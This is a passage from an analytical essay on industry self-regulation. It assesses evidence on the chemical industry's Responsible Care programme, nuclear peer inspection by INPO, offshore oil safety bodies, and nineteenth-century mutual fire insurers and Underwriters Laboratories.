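Compulsory grid rules applied to every utility at once, so researchers can only compare the years before the rules with the years after. But only some American chemical makers belonged to Responsible Care, a voluntary safety and pollution programme, from 1989. Others made similar products under the same laws without joining, so economists could compare the two groups plant by plant.

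### Why the industry wrote its own codes

Only one company ran the plant at Bhopal, but the American public came to think worse of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 per cent. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) reports that Dow Canada polled people by distance from its plants in the early 1980s, and that those within six kilometres held specific opinions about the company.

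The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 member firms produced most of the industry's output, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices covering emergency planning with neighbours, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), workers' health, distribution, and customers' safe use of products. The codes specified which procedures a firm should set up and which specialists it should employ, but set no targets for emissions or accidents. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices.

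Each company graded its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside had to verify it. The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. Instead, executives of leading firms put pressure on slower firms at private meetings, which one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

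Members and non-members both had to obey federal environmental and workplace law throughout, so the studies measure what membership added to regulation. They can't show what the programme would have achieved without regulation.

### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which federal law requires manufacturers to report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members of the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants.

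Adding up pounds of emissions would have treated a war gas like food colouring, so they weighted each of 246 chemicals by how little of it counts as a reportable spill. The law requires emergency action after a spill of one pound of arsenic or 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. A plant's total was

E = Σ (weight of chemical × pounds emitted)

They then estimated how much a plant of a given size normally emits, for each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's relative emissions are the difference between its actual and predicted totals, in standardised units. A positive score means the plant emits more than is normal for its size and branch.

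Firms were more likely to join the programme if they were larger, depended more on chemicals or had well-known names, which King and Lenox measured by asking business students which ones they recognised. All of these firms had a lot to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But members also tended to pollute more than expected for their size and products, and to work in more polluting branches of the industry. Economic theory predicts that a scheme that can't punish its members will attract such firms.

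The next table shows the estimated effect of membership on how much relative emissions improved each year. A negative number means members improved more slowly.

| Comparison | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Member firms against other firms | −0.045 | 0.014 |
| Members' plants against other plants | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| The same firm inside and outside the programme | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| The same plant inside and outside the programme | −0.009 | 0.021 |

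Only the first two estimates are statistically significant. The last two are less likely to be biased by hidden differences between firms, but they rely on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox called the evidence for slower improvement weak, but they were more confident that members had not improved faster.

Another of their results seems to me more telling. After 1990, non-members cut their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members sped up by only about 2 points. The two groups had improved at similar rates in the three earlier years. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside critics' attention to the firms that hadn't joined. Emissions from the whole industry, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so the overall trend alone could have made the programme look like a success.

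### How choosing to join distorts the comparison

A firm's reasons for joining may also affect its emissions. Suppose half of 200 plants join a programme. Without it, 100 dirty plants would each emit 100 tonnes a year, and 100 clean plants would each emit 40 tonnes.

| Who joins | True effect of joining | Members' average | Non-members' average | What a simple comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
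| 80 dirty, 20 clean | 10 tonnes less | 78 | 52 | The programme raises emissions by half |
| 20 dirty, 80 clean | None | 52 | 88 | The programme cuts emissions by 41% |

In the first row, a useful programme looks harmful because dirty firms joined for its reputation, while in the second, a useless programme looks excellent. Comparing changes doesn't fully solve this, because dirty plants often have the cheapest improvements still to make and may improve faster whether they join or not. King and Lenox found this tendency and adjusted for it, but could adjust only for differences they had measured.

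Economists often try to solve the problem with an instrument, which is something that pushes firms to join but doesn't otherwise affect their emissions. Suppose that joining cuts a plant's emissions by 10 tonnes, and that a quirk of local regulation leads 70 per cent of plants to join in one district and 30 per cent in another. If both districts have equal numbers of dirty and clean plants, average emissions will be 63 tonnes in the first and 67 in the second. Dividing the 4-tonne gap by the 40-percentage-point difference in membership gives the correct effect of 10 tonnes per member, even if dirty plants in both districts were keener to join.

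Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for such instruments in a firm's other plants. If local rules forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow could meet the pollution code more cheaply and would be more likely to join, but those rules would give it no new reason to cut pollution at its plant in Louisiana. They also used whether the firm belonged to the association before 1989 and the share of plants in the same branch that belonged to the programme.

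The final version of their study, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline.

An earlier draft, which used fewer plants and concentrated on air pollution per employee, was much less definite. Its main estimate was an increase of about 5 per cent, with a range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. The economists got increases of 7 to 9 per cent only when they let the effect differ between periods, and those were barely significant. Without the instruments, members' plants had looked about a quarter dirtier, so most of that gap reflected which firms had joined. The estimate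 changed too much between versions to be a reliable measure of the effect's size, but neither version found a reduction for the average member.

The instruments could bias the estimate of the programme's effect in either direction. If Dow's engineers took what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the programme would get credit for improvements it hadn't caused. But companies that had joined a lobbying body before 1989 may have been slower to clean up regardless of the programme, which would make it look less effective than it was.

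The plain averages also differ from the regression results. In the draft, members' average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s, against 2.6 per cent for non-members. A few very dirty plants dominate those averages, whereas the regressions give each plant equal weight. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found signs that membership helped at the dirtiest plants, perhaps because their managers learned from better ones. That would matter a good deal to people living nearby. But the draft detected a clear reduction at only about 1 per cent of members' plants.

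Membership may have made pollution worse by leading officials to trust members more. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. Members received fewer planned inspections, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of being inspected didn't fall. If environmental inspectors behaved the same way, which the study didn't test, some firms may have used membership as a substitute for effort to cut pollution.

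### Fewer accidents, at least at first

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they followed 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001 and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12 at other plants, but they were also bigger and may have done more hazardous work. To correct for this, the economists needed a factor that led firms to join without affecting accidents. They used the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal law classed as hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a high share had to install expensive pollution controls whether or not they joined, so joining a programme with a pollution code cost them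 little extra. Those controls clean the air leaving a plant but do little to stop a vessel from bursting.

The results for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year, appear in the economists' presentation of the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

| | All accidents | Process-safety accidents and breaches related to the codes | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
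| Estimated rate without the programme | 4.31 | 6.70 | 1.10 |
| Estimated rate with it | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Reduction | 2.99 (69%) | 5.75 (86%) | 0.60 (not significant) |

I doubt that the reduction was as large as 69 per cent, which would be one of the best results on record for any voluntary scheme. The accidents in the second column are a subset of those in the first, so they can't have been more common, yet the model's figure is 6.70 for the second column and 4.31 for the first. The model also implies that, without the programme, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as other plants did. Even the first two reductions are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 per cent.

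The economists also compared members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics, and estimated that the programme reduced accidents by 0.66 per 100 plants a year. This implies that members' accident rate would have been 2.25 without the programme, rather than the actual 1.59. That reduction of about 30 per cent is easier to believe and still worthwhile. The method would understate the benefit, however, if members' plants were more dangerous in ways that nobody had recorded.

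A reversal between two studies also casts doubt on the explanation of why the instrument works. In the original study, firms with a high share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to join. In the 1996 to 2010 sample described in an appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2017), they were less likely to join, though the years and some of the other variables differ between the studies.

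There are good reasons why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion damages the owner's plant, raises insurance costs and invites lawsuits. Studies cited in the presentation put the property damage from a chemical accident at about $26 million. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that more attention from senior managers can prevent accidents fairly cheaply, because workers have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting emissions often means rebuilding part of a plant, and the benefit goes mostly to strangers. The codes may have worked mainly by reminding executives that preventing accidents was already in their interest. That fits the economic model's prediction that builders manage safety best when accidents hurt the builders themselves.

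Most of Bhopal's victims lived outside the plant, but the OSHA records cover harm to employees. A fall in recorded accidents is therefore only indirect evidence about the danger to neighbours.

Whatever the benefit was, it doesn't seem to have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar model to 1995–2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. It suggests that only the early members gained, or that the rest of the industry caught up. In the same data, accidents became less frequent at plants that OSHA had recently inspected or fined. Inspections and fines may not have caused all of this decline, since an accident can prompt an inspection, and the following year would usually have had fewer accidents anyway.

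### Adding outside auditors

The association first tried peer review. From 1996, people from other chemical companies could examine a member's management systems, but they didn't audit its compliance with the law. Campaigners had already tested members' openness in 1992, when the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. By the percentages Li and colleagues give, about 19 plants answered all nine. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

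By 2002 the law had come to require much of what was in the codes, and some companies were distancing themselves from the programme. That year the association voted for compulsory certification by independent auditors. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, reports that no company wanted another audit, but that most members thought it would improve performance. The requirement took effect in 2005. Every member had to pass its first audit, at headquarters and at a selection of plants, by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

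Outside auditors supplied what critics had said the programme lacked, so their introduction is a useful test. Researchers compared the change in members' records after 2005 with the change in non-members' records over the same years, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups.

| Study | Plants | Years | Estimated effect of certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2018) | 1,136 | 1996–2010 | No significant effect on accidents |
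| *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) | 821 | 1996–2010 | No significant effect on emissions |

In 2014, Li and colleagues argued that certification helps where a scheme is weak and adds nothing where members already have reasons to behave. They relied on an early version of the emissions study, which had found a benefit. The published version does not support the claim that certification helps where a scheme is weak.

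These results don't prove that auditors are useless. Serious accidents are rare, and the 2014 draft counted only 55 at members' plants in sixteen years. Its main estimate was an increase of 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a range from a reduction of 0.44 to an increase of 0.62. Members' average rate was 0.81, so the test might have missed the effect even if certification had halved their accidents. Emissions are easier to measure every year, so the second study's failure to find an effect is more informative.

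The result may also be explained by what the auditors checked. They certified that a company had a system for setting goals and checking its progress, so a company with high emissions could pass if its system was in order. Such audits are independent, but they don't add a performance standard or a penalty for missing one.

The American studies give fairly good evidence that a voluntary scheme without penalties doesn't reduce pollution at the typical member, and weaker evidence that it can prevent some accidents that members already wanted to avoid. They don't show how the same codes would have worked if the association had expelled firms and expulsion had been expensive. King and Lenox think that effective schemes may need informed outsiders with the power to punish, and they point to nuclear operators, whose own inspectors were backed by a federal regulator.

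A trade association may not want to supply that power itself. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, but less once the self-regulatory body existed. Responsible Care may therefore have protected the industry's reputation without making its typical plant cleaner. If it did, careful members had less to fear from careless ones, and so less reason to pay for strict enforcement.

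The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, says that nearly 1,200 members' plants undergo outside audits. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) put members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants 2 per cent above their 2017 level, after a 14 per cent rise in the number of plants reporting them. The 2025 edition put them 6 per cent below the 2017 level. Both figures cover only members, so neither can show how membership affected emissions. Comparing members with non-members requires the association's past membership lists, which Li and colleagues repeatedly requested and the association refused to provide. Researchers could study non-members only because federal law required them to report their emissions and serious accidents too.

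## Peer inspection in nuclear power and attempts to copy it

Several years before Responsible Care, American nuclear operators built a much stricter scheme. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body whose board is made up mostly of their own chief executives.

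Nuclear utilities learned from the Three Mile Island accident that one company's mistake could ruin all the others. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*, and officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Oil Spill Commission's 2011 report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, draws on Rees for a detailed and mostly admiring account of how INPO works.

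### Inspection by rivals

When the Commission wrote its report, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that visit only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, and watched control-room crews work through exercises on a simulator. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected, which government agencies often can't do.

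INPO grades each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). In 2010 about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and tells them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it to the others at that meeting. At a larger dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

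GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, noted that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. INPO can take a complaint to a company's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) stated that it had never needed to suspend a company, but that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance.

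Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, makes that threat credible. It covers property damage, decontamination and lost power at its members' own sites, and charges less to plants with good INPO grades. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and the Commission expected that NEIL's board would soon discuss cancelling the company's cover. Free riding therefore carries a financial penalty, as it did not under Responsible Care. Many insurers cannot judge how carefully their clients' staff work, but NEIL can rely on INPO's inspectors for that. However, NEIL's policies do not cover harm to neighbours, and federal law limits what the owner must pay for an accident.

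The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses and inspects the same plants. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential because it believes staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, part of which INPO wrote, describes an exception. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility hasn't reported it, INPO promises to make sure the NRC finds out.

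### The sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

INPO owes much of its reputation for toughness to Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. According to the Commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant, and several executives then lost their jobs because of INPO's criticism. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described a less flattering sequence of events in a confidential letter to the company's directors in January 1988. Austin (1988), the utility's president, passed the letter on to the NRC.

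Pate's inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". He met the chief executive privately in April 1986, and the NRC's chairman did the same that November. The Commission describes a 5 as triggering a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for another 15 months after receiving one. The NRC ordered it to shut down on 31 March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on duty.

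Sleeping operators first appear in Pate's chronology at that point, although INPO teams had visited three times between December 1985 and October 1986. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) attributed the order to information that the NRC had confirmed early in its own investigation.

INPO was more effective once the plant was closed. Senior managers said the problem was at the plant, not at head office. The chief operating officer told Pate that an outside consultant had confirmed this, but the next day the consultant's president told Pate the opposite. INPO warned the directors that the company's approach had not fundamentally changed, and the NRC also rejected management's explanation. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, after INPO's criticism had become public. Philadelphia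 Electric later decided not to contest a $1.25 million fine, which the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) called the largest in the NRC's history.

Utility executives tend to attribute INPO's success to their own involvement. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credited chief executives and private peer review rather than federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment. At Peach Bottom, INPO diagnosed the management problem well, but the executives left only after a federal order had kept the plant shut for ten months and newspapers had reported the criticism.

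Gunningham and Rees, two academic supporters of self-regulation, argued in a joint article that economists focus too much on individual firms and overlook how an industry can develop a morality of its own. They also argued that outside pressure and the state help explain when self-regulation works.

### Better figures with several possible causes

INPO's own figures show a large improvement.

| | Early 1980s | 2007 |
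|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | over 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant a year | 6 | none at most plants |
| Workers' combined radiation dose | 7 times the 2007 level | – |
| Rate of industrial accidents | 7 times the 2007 level | – |

Some kinds of serious event also became rare. In the 1980s, leaks and ruptures in steam-generator tubes caused several events that INPO classed as significant. By 2007, INPO could cite a lack of such events.

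It is very hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American company that operates a reactor has belonged to it since the beginning, so there are no non-members to compare, as there were among chemical plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO reduced unexpected shutdowns, but such a model depends on assumptions about how the plants would have run without INPO.

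Federal energy statistics put nuclear plants' average output at about 66 per cent of the maximum in 1990, hardly better than in the early 1980s, and at 88 per cent in 2000. If INPO was responsible for the improvement, it took ten years to have much effect, perhaps because few executives feared it before Peach Bottom.

Competition is another possible explanation for the rise in output. The president of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation, said in 1998 that competition was the best thing to have happened to the industry in a long time, and he returned to the point after a record year (NEI 2000). A plant in a competitive market earns nothing while it stands idle. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that deregulation and the mergers that came with it raised reactors' output by about 10 per cent. INPO inspected plants in both kinds of market, so its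 inspections can't easily explain that difference. But average output was already about 77 per cent of capacity in 1995, before any state had restructured its market, so competition can't explain the whole rise either.

The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, just as INPO was starting work, and nobody has found a good way to separate their effects. INPO acknowledges that the record also improved because owners replaced worn steam generators. In some areas, aging equipment made the record worse. Failures of main generators doubled between 1999 and 2003, and INPO responded with special inspections from 2004. It reported three years later that the trend had stabilised.

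Self-interest explains part of the fall in shutdowns. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A plant with six a year would lose about $60 million, which is reason enough for its owner to want fewer. INPO probably contributed by showing owners how the best plants avoided shutdowns and by embarrassing those who didn't learn.

None of these indicators directly measures the risk of a meltdown. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. The chance of such a run would be only about 1 in 90 if the true risk were 1 in 1,000 per reactor each year, and about 40 per cent if it were 1 in 5,000. The record therefore makes a risk of 1 in 1,000 unlikely, but it is weak evidence on whether the risk is below 1 in 5,000.

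### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had corroded a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the coolant. The following year, FirstEnergy's power lines set off the 2003 Northeast blackout.

The hole had grown for years, and INPO evaluated plants about every two years, so its teams had almost certainly visited Davis-Besse while it grew. They had reason to look for it. INPO wrote in 2007 that leaks of borated water had caused notable events since the early 1980s, some involving corrosion, yet it began detailed visits on the subject only in 2003. The NRC also missed the hole. It had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002 at the company's request.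 Davis-Besse is therefore evidence against peer and federal inspection together, since neither made up for the other's failure.

It also shows a weakness in the indicators, because a plant can run for months without an emergency shutdown while its reactor lid corrodes, and postponing an inspection increases the plant's output.

INPO responded thoroughly. It called the discovery a defining moment for the industry, and recommended that managers and supervisors at every plant discuss the case and that plants follow up any abnormal reading they couldn't readily explain. Its teams then checked each plant's response. Few regulators could have spread a lesson through a whole industry so quickly, but INPO did this only after the hole had formed.

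Outsiders can't judge whether INPO usually does better than this, because it shares its evaluations with NEIL and its members but not with the public. Members also avoid using its documents in lawsuits. With the old grades, a researcher could test whether plants that got a 3 or 4 later had more serious events than plants that got a 1. Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid, but it is less clear why grades from twenty years ago need the same protection.

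The secrecy matters more now that INPO inspects plants with good grades less heavily. Since 2021 it has alternated full peer reviews with shorter visits, for which the basic team has four members. INPO bases the team's size on the plant's performance, so a plant with a good grade may get fewer inspectors even if it has an undetected problem.

Critics disagree about the direction of INPO's bias. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) blamed both the industry and the NRC for leaving known safety problems unresolved. Devanney, by contrast, thinks INPO pursues safety with no regard for cost. He also thinks that the big utilities control it and that it has no competitors to keep it efficient.

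INPO avoids campaigning publicly for nuclear power to protect its credibility, but it has sided with the industry against the regulator. Energy Daily's *Industry slams NRC interference, Selin orders IG review* reported that INPO accused NRC staff of intruding on the management of many plants, and that the agency's chairman asked for an investigation.

### An INPO for oil

On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 men and began the largest oil spill in American waters. BP had reported a fall of about 75 per cent in injuries and spills since 1999, and its recent offshore record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. Like the figures at Davis-Besse, these were a poor guide to the risk of disaster. BP had concentrated on minor injuries such as slips and sprains, and paid less attention to the failures that can cause explosions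 at refineries and on rigs.

The Interior Department took much of its offshore regulation from technical standards written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), which also lobbies for the industry. Industry officials told the Oil Spill Commission that these standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that nearly every operator could meet. Federal rules had no meaningful requirements for testing the cement that seals a well, or for the pressure test that checks the seal. For years, API also opposed a rule requiring every company to show that it had a complete system for managing safety.

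The Commission's comparison with Europe is better evidence than the trend. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in U.S. waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places. The Commission attributed the difference to culture and regulation. The Gulf also had many small operators, which may explain some of the difference, but it is too large to dismiss.

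The Commission wanted the oil industry to found its own version of INPO, for reasons much like the nuclear industry's in 1979. One company's blowout had hurt the whole industry, which could easily afford inspectors and had expertise the government would never match. The government also owned the seabed, so it could make membership a condition of drilling there.

It also saw obstacles. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, whereas oil companies move rigs between different rock formations and try out new equipment on them. The companies might refuse to show rivals their technology, and they worried about antitrust claims. The oil industry was also more fragmented, although Rees's description of nuclear utilities as "islands" suggests that they were not a close community either until an accident frightened them.

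The Commission ruled out API, the obvious host for the new body, because it doubted that an organisation that worked by consensus and had a record of opposing safety rules could inspect its own members convincingly. The nuclear industry had avoided this problem by leaving lobbying to a separate organisation. API replied that one accident should not cast doubt on a whole industry, and Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported that API was already developing a deepwater safety programme.

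That programme became the Center for Offshore Safety, which API set up within its own organisation in 2011. Its members agree to audits of their safety management systems and share what they learn from accidents. It has no equivalent of INPO's annual reading of the grades, and no insurer makes membership a practical necessity, as NEIL does for INPO. In 2016 a National Academies committee on offshore safety culture noted that the centre was still part of API and that many offshore companies did not belong, and the committee renewed the call for an independent body.

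The government filled some of the gap. In October 2010 the Interior Department finally adopted the rule on safety management that API had resisted, and in 2013 it added a requirement for outside auditors. These rules apply to every operator in federal waters, including those that never joined the centre.

Nobody yet knows whether the centre has made a disaster less likely. The Gulf has had no spill as large as the one in 2010 since then, but it had also gone three decades without a major spill before 2010, even though operators lost control of wells 79 times between 1996 and 2009 alone.

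### Whether peer inspection can work alone

INPO has several advantages that the chemical and oil schemes lacked. All the operators belong to it and run similar plants, its inspectors understand the work, a bad grade costs an operator money and embarrasses it, and INPO doesn't lobby for the industry. One clear success isn't enough to show which of these are necessary. The offshore centre's weakness fits the view that independence and compulsory membership matter, but the centre lacked so many of INPO's features that its weakness can't be traced to any particular one.

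The American submarine service is a partial test of self-regulation, because no outside body licenses its submarines. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost a submarine about every three years to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, it introduced a certification system called SUBSAFE. Managers responsible for cost and schedule may choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third office enforces the rules. As of 2011, the Navy had not lost a certified submarine. Better technology must have helped, and the Navy is part of the state and has no shareholders. Still, its record suggests that an organisation can check its own work if its inspectors don't answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

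Private schemes without a strong regulator have done much worse. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities persuaded the government to leave coal ash to a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Neither scheme had inspectors like INPO's, so both are weak evidence about peer inspection. Japan's nuclear industry is a closer comparison. Its operators belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international body that runs peer reviews much like INPO's, when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011 after a tsunami that their owner had not prepared for.

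INPO has had the NRC to back it up from the start. In 1991 GAO's *Nuclear regulation* found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC sometimes left INPO to warn the industry of a hazard. That separation may be weakening. In April 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has defended plans for fewer federal inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is robust.

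The same plans come as the industry is gaining companies that have never run a reactor and have no fleet to lose. Of nine firms in a federal programme to start up new designs quickly, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

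## What insurers, testing laboratories and lawsuits achieved

American nuclear operators take peer inspection seriously partly because a bad grade raises their insurance premiums. New England mill owners had arranged for their insurers to inspect their mills almost 150 years earlier. Those insurers recorded the cost of each fire, so fire is a good first case for measuring what private pressure can achieve.

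### Mill owners who insured each other

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Rhode Island, asked his insurer to lower his premium because he had fitted fire doors and other safeguards. Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*, a museum's note on an old insurance map, explains that premiums were rising for all mill owners, whatever their records. The insurer refused, so Allen and other owners founded a mutual company to insure each other's mills. Others founded similar companies, and by 1900 these "factory mutuals" insured about $1 billion of property.

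*The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) gives the fullest account of the system. Atkinson had been president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual since 1878, so he was hardly neutral, but he printed the company's losses in detail. Before he took over, officers visited each mill about once a year and relied on two men's memories to judge risks. Atkinson arranged quarterly inspections and cancelled the insurance of mills he couldn't bring up to standard. He also sorted past losses into ten classes of property. Fire losses equalled more than 60 per cent of premiums in one class and only 10 per cent in another. He raised rates where losses were heavy and pressed those owners for better protection.

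The mutuals also studied why mills burned. According to their records, broken lanterns had caused many fires. Atkinson couldn't find one safe lantern in use, so the company spent five years working with a manufacturer to develop a cheap, safe one. Another fire had spread from loom to loom through a weaving room. Tests showed that 24 per cent of the machine oil evaporated in ten hours at 140°F, a temperature that heavy bearings often reached. Atkinson told the oil makers that he would warn every member against their products. They threatened to sue him, then changed their methods. Fairbairn's colleagues in Manchester had refused to fund research on boilers, but the mutuals paid for every fire and so gained directly from preventing more.

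Automatic sprinklers were the most important remedy. Atkinson made them a condition of insurance from about 1880, although two of his fellow insurers opposed them outright. The work took twenty years, with more than half done in the first ten.

The company paid for 1,927 fires in its first fifty years, at an average cost of 16.5 cents a year per $100 insured. Atkinson estimated that full sprinkler protection would cut the average to 10 cents or less. Sprinklers cost about $1 per $100 of a mill's value. At a saving of 6.5 cents a year, an owner would recover that cost in about 15 years from lower fire losses alone. Sprinklers were a better investment than that, because fires also stopped production. Still, very few owners had installed them before an insurer threatened to cancel their policies.

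Premiums are harder to track, because a mutual refunds to policyholders whatever it doesn't spend. The company's first policies cost about $1 per $100 of cover, and in 1878 it was still collecting about 85 cents before any refund. By 1883 Atkinson claimed that a cotton mill cost much less to insure than a well-built church, school or hospital.

Some of this success came from choosing clients well. The mutuals covered only about 4 per cent of insured American property and avoided crowded city districts, where a careful owner might have a dangerous neighbour. Their accounts also recorded financial losses, not deaths. The Boston company litigated only once, over the Pemberton Mill in Massachusetts, which collapsed in 1860 because of a defective iron post and then caught fire, killing roughly a hundred workers. The insurers questioned whether the collapse had changed the risk in a way their contract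 didn't cover, and the two sides settled for the property's value after the collapse but before the fire.

Atkinson had no power over buildings he didn't insure. He once wrote to the mayor of Boston describing how a planned building would burn and what it would destroy across the street. The city's inspector agreed that the building was dangerous but could do nothing, because it complied with the law. Seven years later, people died when the building burned much as Atkinson had predicted.

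Ordinary fire insurers, which worked for shareholders, did much worse for most of the century. Baranoff, a historian of the industry, explains that competition pushed premiums down until they covered only a normal year's losses, leaving nothing for a citywide fire. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers operating there, so the city's policyholders together recovered only about 40 per cent of what they were owed. Insurers had better results in the 1880s, when local cartels fixed prices. Cartel members could pool their records, and some raised premiums for a missing fire door and lowered them for improvements. Many states responded by banning price-fixing, but after the San Francisco fire of 1906 they began to supervise insurers' rates instead.

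### Underwriters Laboratories and the electrical code

Electric lighting reached the mills in the late 1870s, often through bare wires, and caused many small fires in its first year. The factory mutuals wrote wiring rules, and by 1900 Atkinson's company had not suffered a considerable loss from electricity, but most buildings had no such insurer.

In 1893 fires kept breaking out around the electrical displays at the Chicago world's fair. Worried fire insurers called in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector, according to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a company history. He opened a laboratory with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report in March 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

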